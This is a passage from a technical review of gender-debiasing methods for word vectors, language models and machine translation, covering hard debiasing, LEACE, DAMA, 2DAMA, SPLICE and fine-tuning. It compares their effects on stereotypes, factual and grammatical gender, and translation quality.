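| Analogy score, masculine job titles | 0.694 | 0.640 | 0.655 | 0.639 |

The analogy scores come closest to a test of agreement. Zhou and colleagues took the vector for "doctor", subtracted "good", added the feminine *buena*, and ranked Spanish words by their closeness to the result. The right answer is *doctora*, which agrees with *buena*. The score is the average of one divided by the right answer's rank, so it is 1 if that answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Mitigation raised the scores for feminine titles much more than it lowered those for masculine ones, which supports the view that it can improve the choice of form. But the test covered only job titles with two forms, 58 in Spanish and 23 in French,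 and did not check whether *puerta* (door) would still be paired with a feminine adjective.

The correction makes the directions orthogonal by treating all of their overlap as grammatical. If some of that overlap is stereotype, debiasing will not remove it. The risk is greater because the noun lists used to find the grammatical direction included words for people, such as "woman", whose grammatical and social gender coincide.

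### Is one direction enough?

Protecting a single grammatical gender direction preserves grammar only if that direction holds most of the information about grammatical gender. In Zhou and colleagues' data, linear discriminant analysis predicted a noun's gender correctly 92 per cent of the time in Spanish and 83 per cent in French. A linear boundary therefore separates masculine from feminine nouns fairly well, but this does not show that one direction holds all the information.

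Gonen and colleagues found that hard debiasing leaves much of the effect of grammatical gender in Italian word vectors. They took 529 pairs of inanimate nouns and compared the average similarity of pairs with the same grammatical gender to that of pairs with different genders. In Italian the averages were 0.442 and 0.385, a gap of 0.057. The English translations of the same pairs, used as a baseline, had a gap of only 0.009. Hard debiasing reduced every Italian noun's gender lean to zero, as intended, but the gap shrank only to 0.049, which removed 16.67 per cent of the excess over English.

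Deleting one direction from the 300-dimensional vectors left most of the grammatical signal in the other directions. This is reassuring for grammar but discouraging for debiasing, because social stereotypes can survive in the same way. Gonen and Goldberg had earlier shown that stereotyped words in English still cluster together after hard debiasing.

To remove the grammatical signal, Gonen and colleagues had to retrain the vectors on altered text. They left the nouns unchanged but converted the words around them to feminine forms in Italian and to dictionary forms in German. This at first closed 35 per cent of the excess gap in Italian and 12 per cent in German. After much manual repair, it closed 91.67 per cent in Italian and all of it in German. The Italian lexicon, for instance, had listed *delle* and *dei*, the feminine and masculine forms of "of the", under different dictionary forms,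 so this very common word still signalled gender.

The retrained vectors matched human judgements of similarity slightly better, with the correlation on one Italian test rising from 0.548 to 0.577. They also aligned better with English. However, these tests measure meaning, and a system that writes Italian must also make adjectives agree with nouns, as in *gita lunga*. Gonen and colleagues did not test agreement, and their method deliberately removes the evidence a noun's vector would need to encode gender.

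The grammatical signal can also distort measurements of social bias. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) started from anomalous bias scores for languages with grammatical gender. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, they argue that researchers have to separate out the grammatical signals before they can measure social bias in these languages.

All of these studies used static vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. Newer language models compute contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding words. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) looked for grammatical directions in four such models, using nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. Xiao and Li put the nouns into short neutral templates or took them from Wikipedia sentences.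 They then removed the grammatical direction and measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns disappeared, and how much of the gap between paired job titles such as *profesor* and *profesora* remained. The best score on each measure is 1.

| Way of finding the direction | Gap removed, inanimate nouns | Gap kept, job titles |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two group averages | 0.930 | 0.821 |
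| Linear support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| LDA, as in Zhou and colleagues | 0.442 | 0.869 |

The simplest method did best overall. Xiao and Li conclude that grammatical gender is better understood as a shift between masculine and feminine nouns than as a boundary between them. The scores support a narrower conclusion, that a boundary can separate the two groups well without giving the best direction to remove. The groups could still be linearly separable.

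It is also unclear how Xiao and Li measured the remaining gaps. In one place they describe measuring them along the direction they had just removed, where every word would score zero. Elsewhere they define the gap for nouns along a semantic direction, which fits the published figures better. They prefer templates, which removed more of the gap for inanimate nouns in all six combinations of language and model, but unweighted Wikipedia sentences balanced the two scores better in three of the six. Xiao and Li measured only the geometry of the embeddings, so it is unknown whether the models would still produce correct articles and adjectives after the change.

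### Debiased vectors in translation systems

A change in word vectors matters to users only if it changes what a system writes. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024) inserted debiased vectors into OPUS-MT, a family of open-source translation models, and translated from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. They measured gender accuracy on the 1,584 WinoMT sentences that go against stereotypes, such as those with a female doctor.

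The first obstacle was tokenisation. Translation systems split text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and each token has its own vector. If a system splits "doctor" into "doc" and "tor", no single vector represents the job, and each fragment may also serve in unrelated words. Iluz and colleagues tried debiasing every token, all job titles, and only those job titles that the system stores as one token. Debiasing every token garbled the translations so badly that gender scores became meaningless. The other two options gave these accuracies, in per cent:

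| Vectors debiased | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| All job titles | 60.9 | 48.3 | 41.0 |
| Only job titles stored as one token | 61.9 | 48.4 | 41.2 |

German improved by 4.2 points, Hebrew by 2.8 and Russian by only 0.2. Each debiased result comes from the best combination of vectors and method among those compared, so a developer who had to choose in advance might gain less. Iluz and colleagues suggest that token splitting explains part of the difference between languages. In German, 83 per cent of job titles were stored as one token, compared with 65 per cent in Hebrew and 59 per cent in Russian. Three languages are too few to test this explanation, and Hebrew gained far more than Russian despite a similar share of single-token titles. Russian often uses a masculine job title for a woman, which limits what a test based on nouns can detect.

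It also mattered which set of vectors Iluz and colleagues changed. A translation model has one set for reading the source (the encoder input), one for reading the translation so far (the decoder input) and one for choosing the next token (the decoder output). Besides hard debiasing, they tried two methods based on classifiers. INLP finds a direction that a linear classifier uses to detect gender and removes it, while LEACE makes gender undetectable to every linear classifier with the smallest possible change. The average accuracy over the three languages, in per cent, was 48.1 before debiasing and changed as follows:

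| Vectors debiased | Hard debiasing | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | 49.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder input | 48.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Decoder output | 48.0 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

INLP and LEACE lowered accuracy by almost five points at the encoder but raised it at the decoder. Hard debiasing helped only at the encoder. Iluz and colleagues attribute the contrast to INLP and LEACE being linear and hard debiasing being nonlinear. This explanation is incomplete because the central step of hard debiasing, *w* − (*w*·*s*)*s*, is also linear.

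On ordinary text, hard debiasing and LEACE reduced BLEU slightly. INLP showed a clearer tradeoff between gender accuracy and BLEU, which suggests that it removed information the translation model needed. Hard debiasing and LEACE may have harmed grammar more than their small losses suggest, because BLEU gives little weight to a wrong word ending.

For hard debiasing at the encoder, Iluz and colleagues also had the Hebrew output checked by hand. Debiasing had changed 184 of the 1,584 translations. In 32 per cent of those 184, the noun for the person the pronoun referred to went from the wrong gender to the right one, and in 3 per cent it went from right to wrong. That is about 59 corrections and 6 new errors, a net gain of roughly 3 percentage points over the whole set. In the remaining 65 per cent, the noun's gender did not change.

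Some of those other changes affected the other person in the sentence. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit", the auditor became female in the translation while the salesperson's gender stayed the same. Iluz and colleagues do not count this as a mistake, because the source leaves the auditor's gender open, but it shows that debiasing can change forms that the accuracy score does not measure. The annotators classified the gender of job titles, so their figures do not show whether verbs and adjectives still agreed with those titles.

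### Certainty about ambiguous sources

When the source is ambiguous, a single translation doesn't show whether the system was only slightly more likely to produce that form or would never have produced another. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, therefore drew 128 random translations of each sentence and measured how much they varied. They tested OPUS-MT before and after hard debiasing, using the configuration that Iluz and colleagues had checked by hand.

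Their main measure is similarity-sensitive entropy, or S3E. They calculate the average similarity of each translation *y* to all the sampled translations, using vectors that represent whole sentences. The surprisal of *y* is the negative logarithm of that average, and the entropy *H* is the average surprisal over the samples. If all 128 translations are identical, *H* is 0. If half are masculine and half feminine, with a similarity of 0.5 between the two versions, each translation has an average similarity of 0.75, and *H* is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29.

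Staliūnaitė and colleagues also calculated a simpler gender entropy, which uses only the noun's gender and so can miss variation elsewhere in the sentence. When OPUS-MT translated one English sentence about a female courier into Russian, it always used a masculine noun but varied between a masculine and a feminine verb for "thanked". Gender entropy was 0, while S3E was 0.65. S3E therefore captures variation in words that should agree with the noun, but does not show whether they do.

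An unbiased system should vary more when the source leaves gender open than when a pronoun settles it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues express this as a relative difference:

Δ*H* = (*H* for unambiguous sources − *H* for ambiguous sources) / the average of the two.

A negative value is the aim. They made sources ambiguous by replacing "he" or "she" with "they", treated as compatible with either gender. Staliūnaitė and colleagues calculated gender accuracy and Δ*H* on WinoMT, and COMET on general translation test sets. The results before and after debiasing were:

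| Target language | Gender accuracy (%) | COMET | Δ*H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67.95 → 68.13 | 84.90 → 84.86 | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| French | 64.27 → 64.79 | 83.56 → 83.55 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| Ukrainian | 45.34 → 46.12 | 70.79 → 70.79 | −0.10 → −0.09 |
| Russian | 48.57 → 48.42 | 79.37 → 79.36 | −0.08 → 0.08 |

Accuracy and COMET barely changed. One likely reason accuracy changed so little is that the WinoMT sentences here include stereotypical roles, which leave less to correct than the set Iluz and colleagues used. Δ*H* improved in French but worsened in Russian. Entropy on ambiguous sources fell in all four languages, from 1.12 to 0.89 in Spanish and from 1.68 to 0.97 in Russian, so the debiased systems produced less varied translations where variety was the aim. Δ*H* improved in French because entropy fell even more on unambiguous sources.

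An earlier version of the study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), reports somewhat more favourable results. Most cues that can sway a system's choice of gender, such as stereotypes and personal names, had smaller effects on entropy after debiasing. In French, for example, the effect of adding a personal name fell from 0.54 to 0.19, but in Ukrainian and Russian it grew.

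These averages can conceal errors, as translations of "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" show. In Spanish, debiasing raised the number of feminine translations from 43 to 55 out of 128. In Ukrainian, it raised the number from 72 to all 128, the correct result. But when "they" replaced "she" in the sentence, debiasing changed the Ukrainian translations from all masculine to all feminine. This is overgeneralisation, because the system still assigned a single gender without evidence.

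Entropy alone would not have revealed the switch. For the sentence with "they", S3E was 2.38 when all the Ukrainian nouns were masculine and 2.03 when all were feminine. Both values were well above zero because the translations also differed in wording unrelated to the mechanic's gender.

Tower+ 9B, a newer and more capable language model that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested without debiasing, did better than the debiased system. In Spanish, it reached 86.91 per cent gender accuracy and a COMET score of 89.10, but its gender accuracy in Russian was only 51.44 per cent. Its Δ*H* was negative in all four languages, from −0.15 in Spanish to −0.74 in French.

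## Erasing stereotypes inside a model while keeping factual gender

A language model represents the text so far as vectors, which each layer updates, and uses the final vectors to compute the probability of each possible next word. Researchers can edit these hidden vectors, or the weights that produce them, without retraining the model. The hard part is removing stereotypes while keeping factual gender, which Limisiewicz and colleagues call the dual debiasing problem. An edit should make "he" and "she" equally likely after "The salesperson laughed because" but keep the preference for "he" after "The king laughed because". Both preferences are gaps between the probabilities of the same two words, so a method that simply closes the gap also removes the correct preference for "he" after "king".

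### Separating the two signals

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, looked for stereotypical and factual gender information in three English models that fill in blanks (two sizes of BERT and a small ELECTRA). To measure a stereotype, they hid the pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring". They calculated the logarithm of the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" with "nurse" visible, then subtracted the same value with "nurse" hidden. If "he" is twice as likely as "she" when "nurse" is hidden, but only half as likely when it is visible, the score is ln 0.5 − ln 2, or about −1.39. A negative score means that seeing the noun makes "she" relatively more likely.

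The actual average for "nurse" was −1.84. "Salesperson" leaned slightly female in two of the three models, although it is a male-dominated job according to labour statistics. A method that took its stereotypes from job statistics would therefore adjust this word in the wrong direction.

To measure factual gender, Limisiewicz and Mareček hid the noun and showed the pronoun. They trained a probe, a small add-on that rotates the model's hidden vectors into new coordinates and learns how strongly each coordinate reflects the stereotype and the pronoun's gender. The stereotype took up 18 to 80 coordinates, in models whose vectors have 256 to 1,024. A plain filter deletes all of these coordinates, while a selective filter keeps those that matter more for factual gender than for the stereotype.

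The table gives the mean squared score after filtering the top layer. The score should be low for the 104 neutral nouns and stay high for the 26 nouns that have a gender by definition.

| Model | Neutral nouns: original | Plain filter | Selective filter | Gendered nouns: original | Plain filter | Selective filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.504 | 0.136 | 0.184 | 6.177 | 2.914 | 3.780 |
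| BERT large | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 1.363 | 0.701 | 1.156 |
| ELECTRA | 0.367 | 0.124 | 0.186 | 1.360 | 0.100 | 0.901 |

In ELECTRA, the plain filter removed 93 per cent of the score for gendered nouns, while the selective filter removed only 34 per cent. But the selective filter left about half of the stereotype score, and the plain filter left a third. The signals for stereotypes and factual gender partly overlap.

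With either filter, ELECTRA's accuracy at predicting missing words also fell from 49.9 per cent to about 43 per cent, while BERT large lost only 0.1 points. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the method could preserve gender agreement between nouns and pronouns in generated text, but they tested only English, where such agreement involves little more than the pronoun.

### Building the edit into the weights

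In *Debiasing Algorithm Through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) changed the model's weights instead of its hidden vectors. Their method, DAMA, adds no parameters and doesn't slow the model down. They applied it to LLaMA, Meta's family of text generators with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

They first located the stereotype by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and record what each component of the model computes.
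2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "lifeguard", so that the model can no longer identify the job.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded output of one component at one position in the text.

If the preference for "he" or "she" returns in the third step, that component helps carry it. In the 7B model, two groups of feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, had the clearest effects. One group was near the input, at the job title, and the other was in layers 18 to 25 of 32, at the last word of the prompt. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the mid-upper layers, partly because these seemed to carry less factual gender.

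DAMA finds the directions that link stereotyped prompts to the outputs "he", "she" and "they". It then multiplies each chosen layer's output weights by a matrix that sets those directions to zero. In the 7B model, this removed 256 of 4,096 dimensions in each of nine layers.

To measure the effect, Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted a linear model to the gap between the two pronouns:

P("he") − P("she") = *a*ₛ*x*ₛ + *a*_f*x*_f + *b*.

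Here *x*ₛ is a human rating of how strongly a noun is stereotyped as male or female, and *x*_f rates its gender by definition. Both run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The coefficients *a*ₛ and *a*_f measure how much each rating influences the model, and *b* is the model's general preference for "he". "Lifeguard" has a stereotype rating of 0.6 and a factual rating of 0. With the original 7B coefficients, the predicted gap is 0.6 × 0.235 + 0.072, or about 21 percentage points. In one published example, the actual gap was 15 points.

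DAMA reduced the stereotype coefficient in this model from 0.235 to −0.005, close to the ideal of zero, but it also reduced the factual coefficient from 0.320 to 0.038. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and "of" became the most likely next word. Limisiewicz and colleagues had kept words with a factual gender out of the data used for the edit, hoping to preserve the factual signal, but the edit still removed most of it.

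Larger models showed the same side effect to a lesser degree. In the 13B model, the stereotype coefficient fell from 0.270 to 0.148 and the factual one from 0.351 to 0.222. In the 65B model, they fell from 0.249 to 0.185 and from 0.316 to 0.251, respectively.

### LEACE as a constrained problem

DAMA requires the researcher to choose in advance how many dimensions to remove. LEACE, which also appeared among the methods for debiasing word vectors, works this out from the data. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, state the task as an optimisation problem. Let *X* be a hidden vector and *Z* the signal to erase, both shifted so that their averages are zero. The aim is to find the matrix *P* that

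minimises E‖*PX* − *X*‖² subject to Cov(*PX*, *Z*) = 0.

The first part minimizes the average squared change to the vectors, and the second requires the edited vectors to have no covariance with the unwanted signal.

If vectors have zero covariance with a label, no linear classifier can predict the label from them better than one that ignores them and always gives the same output. This holds for the usual convex measures of error. For a label with two classes, such as male and female, zero covariance means that both classes have the same average vector. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, so its average output is also the same for both classes. With a convex measure, the average error within a class is at least as large as the error at the class's average output, so always giving that average output would do at least as well.

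The solution is *P* = *I* − *W*⁺*QW*. The matrix *W* whitens the data, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates correlate. *Q* projects onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with *Z*, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening.

An invented example shows why the whitening matters. Suppose a hidden vector has two uncorrelated coordinates, *x*₁ with variance 4 and *x*₂ with variance 1, and both have the same covariance with gender. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ has no covariance with gender, so a valid edit must produce vectors that depend only on this difference. An ordinary perpendicular projection gives (0.5, −0.5) times the difference, with an average squared change of 2.5. LEACE gives (0.8, −0.2) times the difference, with an average squared change of 1.6, because it preserves more of the first coordinate, which varies more.

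The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but the later layers of a language model are nonlinear and may recover what LEACE has hidden. The guarantee also concerns averages, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that classes with equal means can still differ in how a linear score ranks their members. For example, if the scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 in one class and all 0 in the other, both classes average 0, but a randomly chosen member of the first outranks one of the second 75 per cent of the time.

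A small edit can also do great harm if it erases information the model needs. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 13B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.66. Language models thus rely heavily on at least some grammatical information that LEACE can erase. Belrose and colleagues did not test grammatical gender, but an edit that removed it along with the stereotype could plausibly make the model use the wrong forms of articles and adjectives.

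### 2DAMA and its theorem

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues introduce 2DAMA, which combines DAMA with LEACE and adds protection for factual gender. The erasure uses 2,409 English prompts about 219 jobs, and the protection uses 286 prompts about 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen".

Their theorem describes when LEACE would spare factual gender without any protection. Let *Z*_b be the stereotype and *Z*_f the factual signal. The theorem has two conditions:

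- *Z*_b and *Z*_f are conditionally independent given *X*. Once the hidden vector is known, the strength of the stereotype gives no further information about factual gender.
- *X* covaries with the two signals in orthogonal subspaces, so the directions that carry one are at right angles to those that carry the other.

If both hold, erasing *Z*_b with LEACE leaves Cov(*PX*, *Z*_f) equal to Cov(*X*, *Z*_f).

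Limisiewicz and colleagues themselves consider conditional independence unlikely in a real model. Orthogonality is also doubtful, because the stereotypical and factual gender signals both help the model choose between "he" and "she". DAMA's effect on "The boy stayed up because" suggests that the two signals share directions.

The second condition also needs a correction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) shows that the subspaces must be orthogonal after whitening, and whitening can change the angles between them. The proof of the 2DAMA theorem assumes that the whitening matrix preserves right angles, which is not true in general. In the two-coordinate example, the stereotype has covariances (1, 1). If factual gender has covariances (1, −1), the two are at right angles, yet LEACE changes the factual covariances to (1.6,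 −0.4). LEACE would leave factual covariances of (4, −1) unchanged, even though they are not at right angles to (1, 1).

In practice, 2DAMA gives up the guarantee and uses a threshold *t* to determine whether to erase or keep each direction. The paper describes this threshold in two opposite ways. According to the main text, the method erases directions that correlate *t* times more with factual gender than with the stereotype, which would remove the factual gender it is meant to protect. According to a figure caption, it keeps a direction if the stereotype's covariance is below the threshold. The appendix supports the caption, since a higher *t* preserves more factual gender and removes less of the stereotype. 2DAMA therefore appears to keep a direction when its stereotype share is less than *t* times its factual share. At *t* = 0.05, the stereotype share must be less than a twentieth of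 the factual share, and at *t* = 1 it only has to be smaller.

### Results in English

These results are for Llama 2 13B with *t* = 0.05. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. ΔS here comes from WinoBias, an English test of whether a model links a pronoun to the right job title.

| Version | Stereotype influence (*a*ₛ) | Factual influence (*a*_f) | ΔS | Perplexity |
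|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 | 19.68 |
| DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 26.4 | 18.94 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 | 19.67 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 | 19.90 |

Editing with LEACE removed 60 per cent of the stereotype's influence and 51 per cent of the factual influence. 2DAMA restored 29 per cent of the loss in the factual coefficient (0.047 of 0.163), but undid 14 per cent of the reduction in stereotype influence. It was therefore more selective than LEACE, though over a third of the original factual influence was still missing.

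The gain did not carry over to Llama 3 8B. Factual influence rose from 0.157 with LEACE editing to 0.209 with 2DAMA, but stereotype influence also rose, from 0.084 to 0.140. Stereotype influence increased slightly more than factual influence, so much of the apparent protection of factual gender may have come from editing less.

The covariances inside Llama 2 13B are consistent with this. Factual gender was concentrated in a few directions with high covariance, while the stereotype was spread thinly over many. At *t* = 0.05, 2DAMA kept only 12 to 22 directions in each layer and erased 304 to 782. This removed about 99 per cent of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54 to 69 per cent of the covariance with factual gender, depending on the layer.

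SPLICE, by Holstege and colleagues, protects the factual signal more strictly. It keeps the LEACE condition and also requires the covariance with the factual signal to stay exactly the same. Protection usually requires a larger edit. In the two-coordinate example, preserving the factual covariances (1, −1) leaves the perpendicular projection as the only option, so the average squared change rises from 1.6 to 2.5.

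They tested SPLICE on the last layer of Llama models, measuring how much a one-point rise in each rating multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no influence, and the scale is not comparable with *a*ₛ and *a*_f:

| Model | Rating | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
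| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE preserved the influence of factual gender better than LEACE in both models, but that influence still grew by about two thirds in Llama 2 13B and fell by almost a third in Llama 3 8B. Keeping the covariance in the vectors unchanged therefore does not guarantee that the model will behave the same way. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where DAMA and 2DAMA make many of their edits. Holstege and colleagues mention preserving grammatical gender as a possible use, but their experiments on gender were in English.

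### Translation into German, Czech and Russian

Limisiewicz and colleagues also applied 2DAMA to ALMA-R 13B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for translation. They prompted the model for the start of a translation, at the point where the next word reveals gender. For "The nurse is busy", the German would begin with *Der* or *Die*. In the Czech prompts, the next word would be one such as *ten* or *ta* ("that"), or *byl* or *byla* ("was").

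They edited 11 layers and measured ΔS and ΔG on WinoMT and on BUG, a similar test of naturally occurring sentences. The quality scores are for translation from English on general text.

| Version | ΔS, WinoMT | ΔG, WinoMT | ΔS, BUG | ΔG, BUG | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 32.5 | 58.1 | 86.7 |
| German, LEACE editing | 20.5 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 33.6 | 55.4 | 85.3 |
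| German, 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 27.8 | 54.8 | 85.1 |
| German, 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 7.7 | 28.4 | 55.4 | 85.4 |
| Czech, original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 53.8 | 89.7 |
| Czech, LEACE editing | 21.6 | 17.7 | 10.4 | 18.0 | 50.1 | 88.6 |
| Czech, 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 11.0 | 49.9 | 88.5 |
| Czech, 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 50.4 | 88.8 |

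On WinoMT, LEACE editing reduced the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles (ΔS) but widened the gap between men and women (ΔG). The gap widened most in Czech, where ΔG rose from 2.1 to 17.7. A system would produce this pattern if it began using masculine forms for more people. Limisiewicz and colleagues do not report overall gender accuracy for these systems, so the lower ΔS is not evidence that more people received the correct form.

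On WinoMT, 2DAMA only partly corrected the gap between men and women, and neither threshold worked well for both languages. At *t* = 0.05, ΔG returned to 3.3 in German, slightly better than the original, but stayed at 14.6 in Czech. At *t* = 1, ΔG in Czech fell to 7.2, still more than three times the original, while ΔG in German fell to −10.1, a gap in favour of women about as large as the gap in favour of men after LEACE editing.

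2DAMA did not repair translation quality either. Every edit lowered chrF by roughly three points for translation into German and three to four for translation into Czech, but by at most 0.5 points for translation into English. Wrong gender endings may explain part of the loss, but each changes only a few letters, so a loss of this size on general text suggests that other wording changed as well.

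Limisiewicz and colleagues then edited the model with prompts in one language and tested it in others, again with *t* = 0.05. Russian had no prompts of its own. Each cell gives ΔS and then ΔG on WinoMT:

| Prompts used | German | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 30.5, 3.7 | 26.3, 2.1 | 10.2, 25.7 |
| English | 28.5, 11.1 | 21.2, 7.9 | 7.0, 31.4 |
| German | 14.4, 3.3 | 15.1, 21.6 | 4.0, 31.3 |
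| Czech | 24.3, 6.2 | 17.2, 14.6 | 3.9, 32.0 |
| All three | 24.0, 8.1 | 18.7, 23.2 | 1.3, 33.4 |

German prompts reduced ΔS in Czech more than Czech prompts did, which suggests that the model stores some stereotypes in a form that several languages share. The exact sizes are less certain, because the German result with German prompts is 14.4 here but 22.6 in the previous table for what appears to be the same configuration, and the paper does not explain the difference.

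In Russian, ΔS fell from 10.2 to as little as 1.3, meaning the system became less sensitive to stereotypes. But ΔG rose from an already high 25.7 to 33.4, meaning it did even worse on women relative to men. More frequent use of masculine forms would produce both changes. The near-zero ΔS is weak evidence of improvement because there are no figures for accuracy or translation quality for the edited Russian system.

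None of these scores measures agreement across the sentence. WinoMT checks only one noun, and chrF gives little weight to a wrong ending. The prompts used for editing also concern only people. The 13 protected pairs include "king" but not "spoon" or "fork", so the method does not explicitly protect the *die* that German requires before *Gabel* (fork). The German form *der* is also masculine in *Das ist der* ("This is the") but feminine in *Ich war dort mit der* ("I was there with the"). An edit has to weaken the stereotype in both contexts without disturbing the case system that determines which gender *der* marks.

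### Gender features shared between languages

The transfer from German prompts to Czech also raises the possibility that languages share internal features for grammatical gender itself. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages.

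They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden vector into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They also trained classifiers to recognise grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense from the model's middle layer. For each property and language, they selected the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. Up to half of these features overlapped between languages, and one was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

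To test whether the shared features mattered, Brinkmann and colleagues removed them and ran the classifiers again. In Llama-3-8B, removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced average performance across the grammatical properties to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64 per cent, so the classifiers relied mostly on a small set of multilingual features.

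They also changed single features while the model translated between languages including English, French and German. This often switched the gender, number or tense of the output, and their classifiers rarely detected changes in the other properties, which is encouraging for targeted editing. But the switch did not always work, and it sometimes required feature values far outside the normal range, which led to nonsensical text. Some features that strongly affected the classifiers had little effect on what the model wrote.

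Features shared across languages can help or harm debiasing. Brinkmann and colleagues expect that edits made in one language will often carry over to others, which would help developers who have bias data only for English. But an edit that reduces the link between "nurse" and "she" in English could also weaken a feature the model uses to choose *la* before *puerta* (door) in Spanish, and an English test would not reveal this. The experiments do not show whether the features for grammatical gender also carry stereotypes. If they do, a debiasing method would need to protect the gender of ordinary nouns explicitly, as 2DAMA is meant to do for kings and queens.

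Removing masculine features to reduce a bias towards men could also make a model less reliable at distinguishing singular from plural, so grammatical number may need protecting too. Features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6 per cent, compared with an average of 13.9 per cent between grammatical properties. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this overlap to words that mark both at once, such as the French pronoun *il* ("he").

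## Fine-tuning translators on small balanced sets

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on new examples, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned three translation systems on a few hundred sentences about men and women at work, and measured both gender accuracy and general translation quality. Their study gives the clearest measurements of a tradeoff between the two, although the systems date from 2020 and were much smaller than today's language models.

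### The 388 sentences

Every English sentence in the set has the form "The [profession] finished [his or her] work". Saunders and Byrne used 194 professions from US labour statistics, each in a masculine and a feminine version. They machine-translated the sentences into German, Spanish and Hebrew and corrected the translations by hand.

A German pair of this kind would be *Der Ingenieur beendete seine Arbeit* and *Die Ingenieurin beendete ihre Arbeit* ("The engineer finished his/her work"). The article, noun and stem of the possessive change with the person's gender, while the possessive's ending agrees with the feminine noun *Arbeit* (work). In Spanish, only the article and noun would change (*El ingeniero terminó su trabajo* and *La ingeniera terminó su trabajo*), because *su* means both "his" and "her". Sentences like these teach a system to match a job title to a pronoun, but they contain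 no adjectives or participles that agree with the person.

The German system had been trained on 17.5 million sentence pairs, the Spanish one on 10 million from United Nations documents, and the Hebrew one on only 185,000 from TED talks. Fine-tuning each took minutes on a single graphics processor.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model trained on a narrow set of new examples can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, 2021) describes forgetting and overfitting to the new data as standard risks of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, and training on 388 sentences about finishing work does not penalise changes that make its translations of news articles worse.

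Saunders and Byrne tested two stopping points. In one version they stopped when BLEU on ordinary validation text had fallen by 5 per cent. In the other they continued until the system had roughly converged, meaning that further training on the 388 sentences brought little improvement. BLEU here refers to separate general test sets, and accuracy is gender accuracy on WinoMT, in per cent:

| Version | German BLEU | German accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Hebrew BLEU | Hebrew accuracy |
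|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1 | 27.8 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
| Early stopping | 40.8 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 68.6 | 22.9 | 65.7 |
| Convergence | 36.5 | 85.3 | 25.3 | 72.4 | 22.5 | 72.6 |

In German, BLEU fell by 1.9 points as accuracy rose by the first 18.2 points, a loss of about 0.1 for each point gained. It fell by another 4.3 points over the next 7 points of accuracy, or about 0.6 for each. Spanish and Hebrew lost less in total, 2.5 and 1.3 BLEU points, for similar gains in accuracy.

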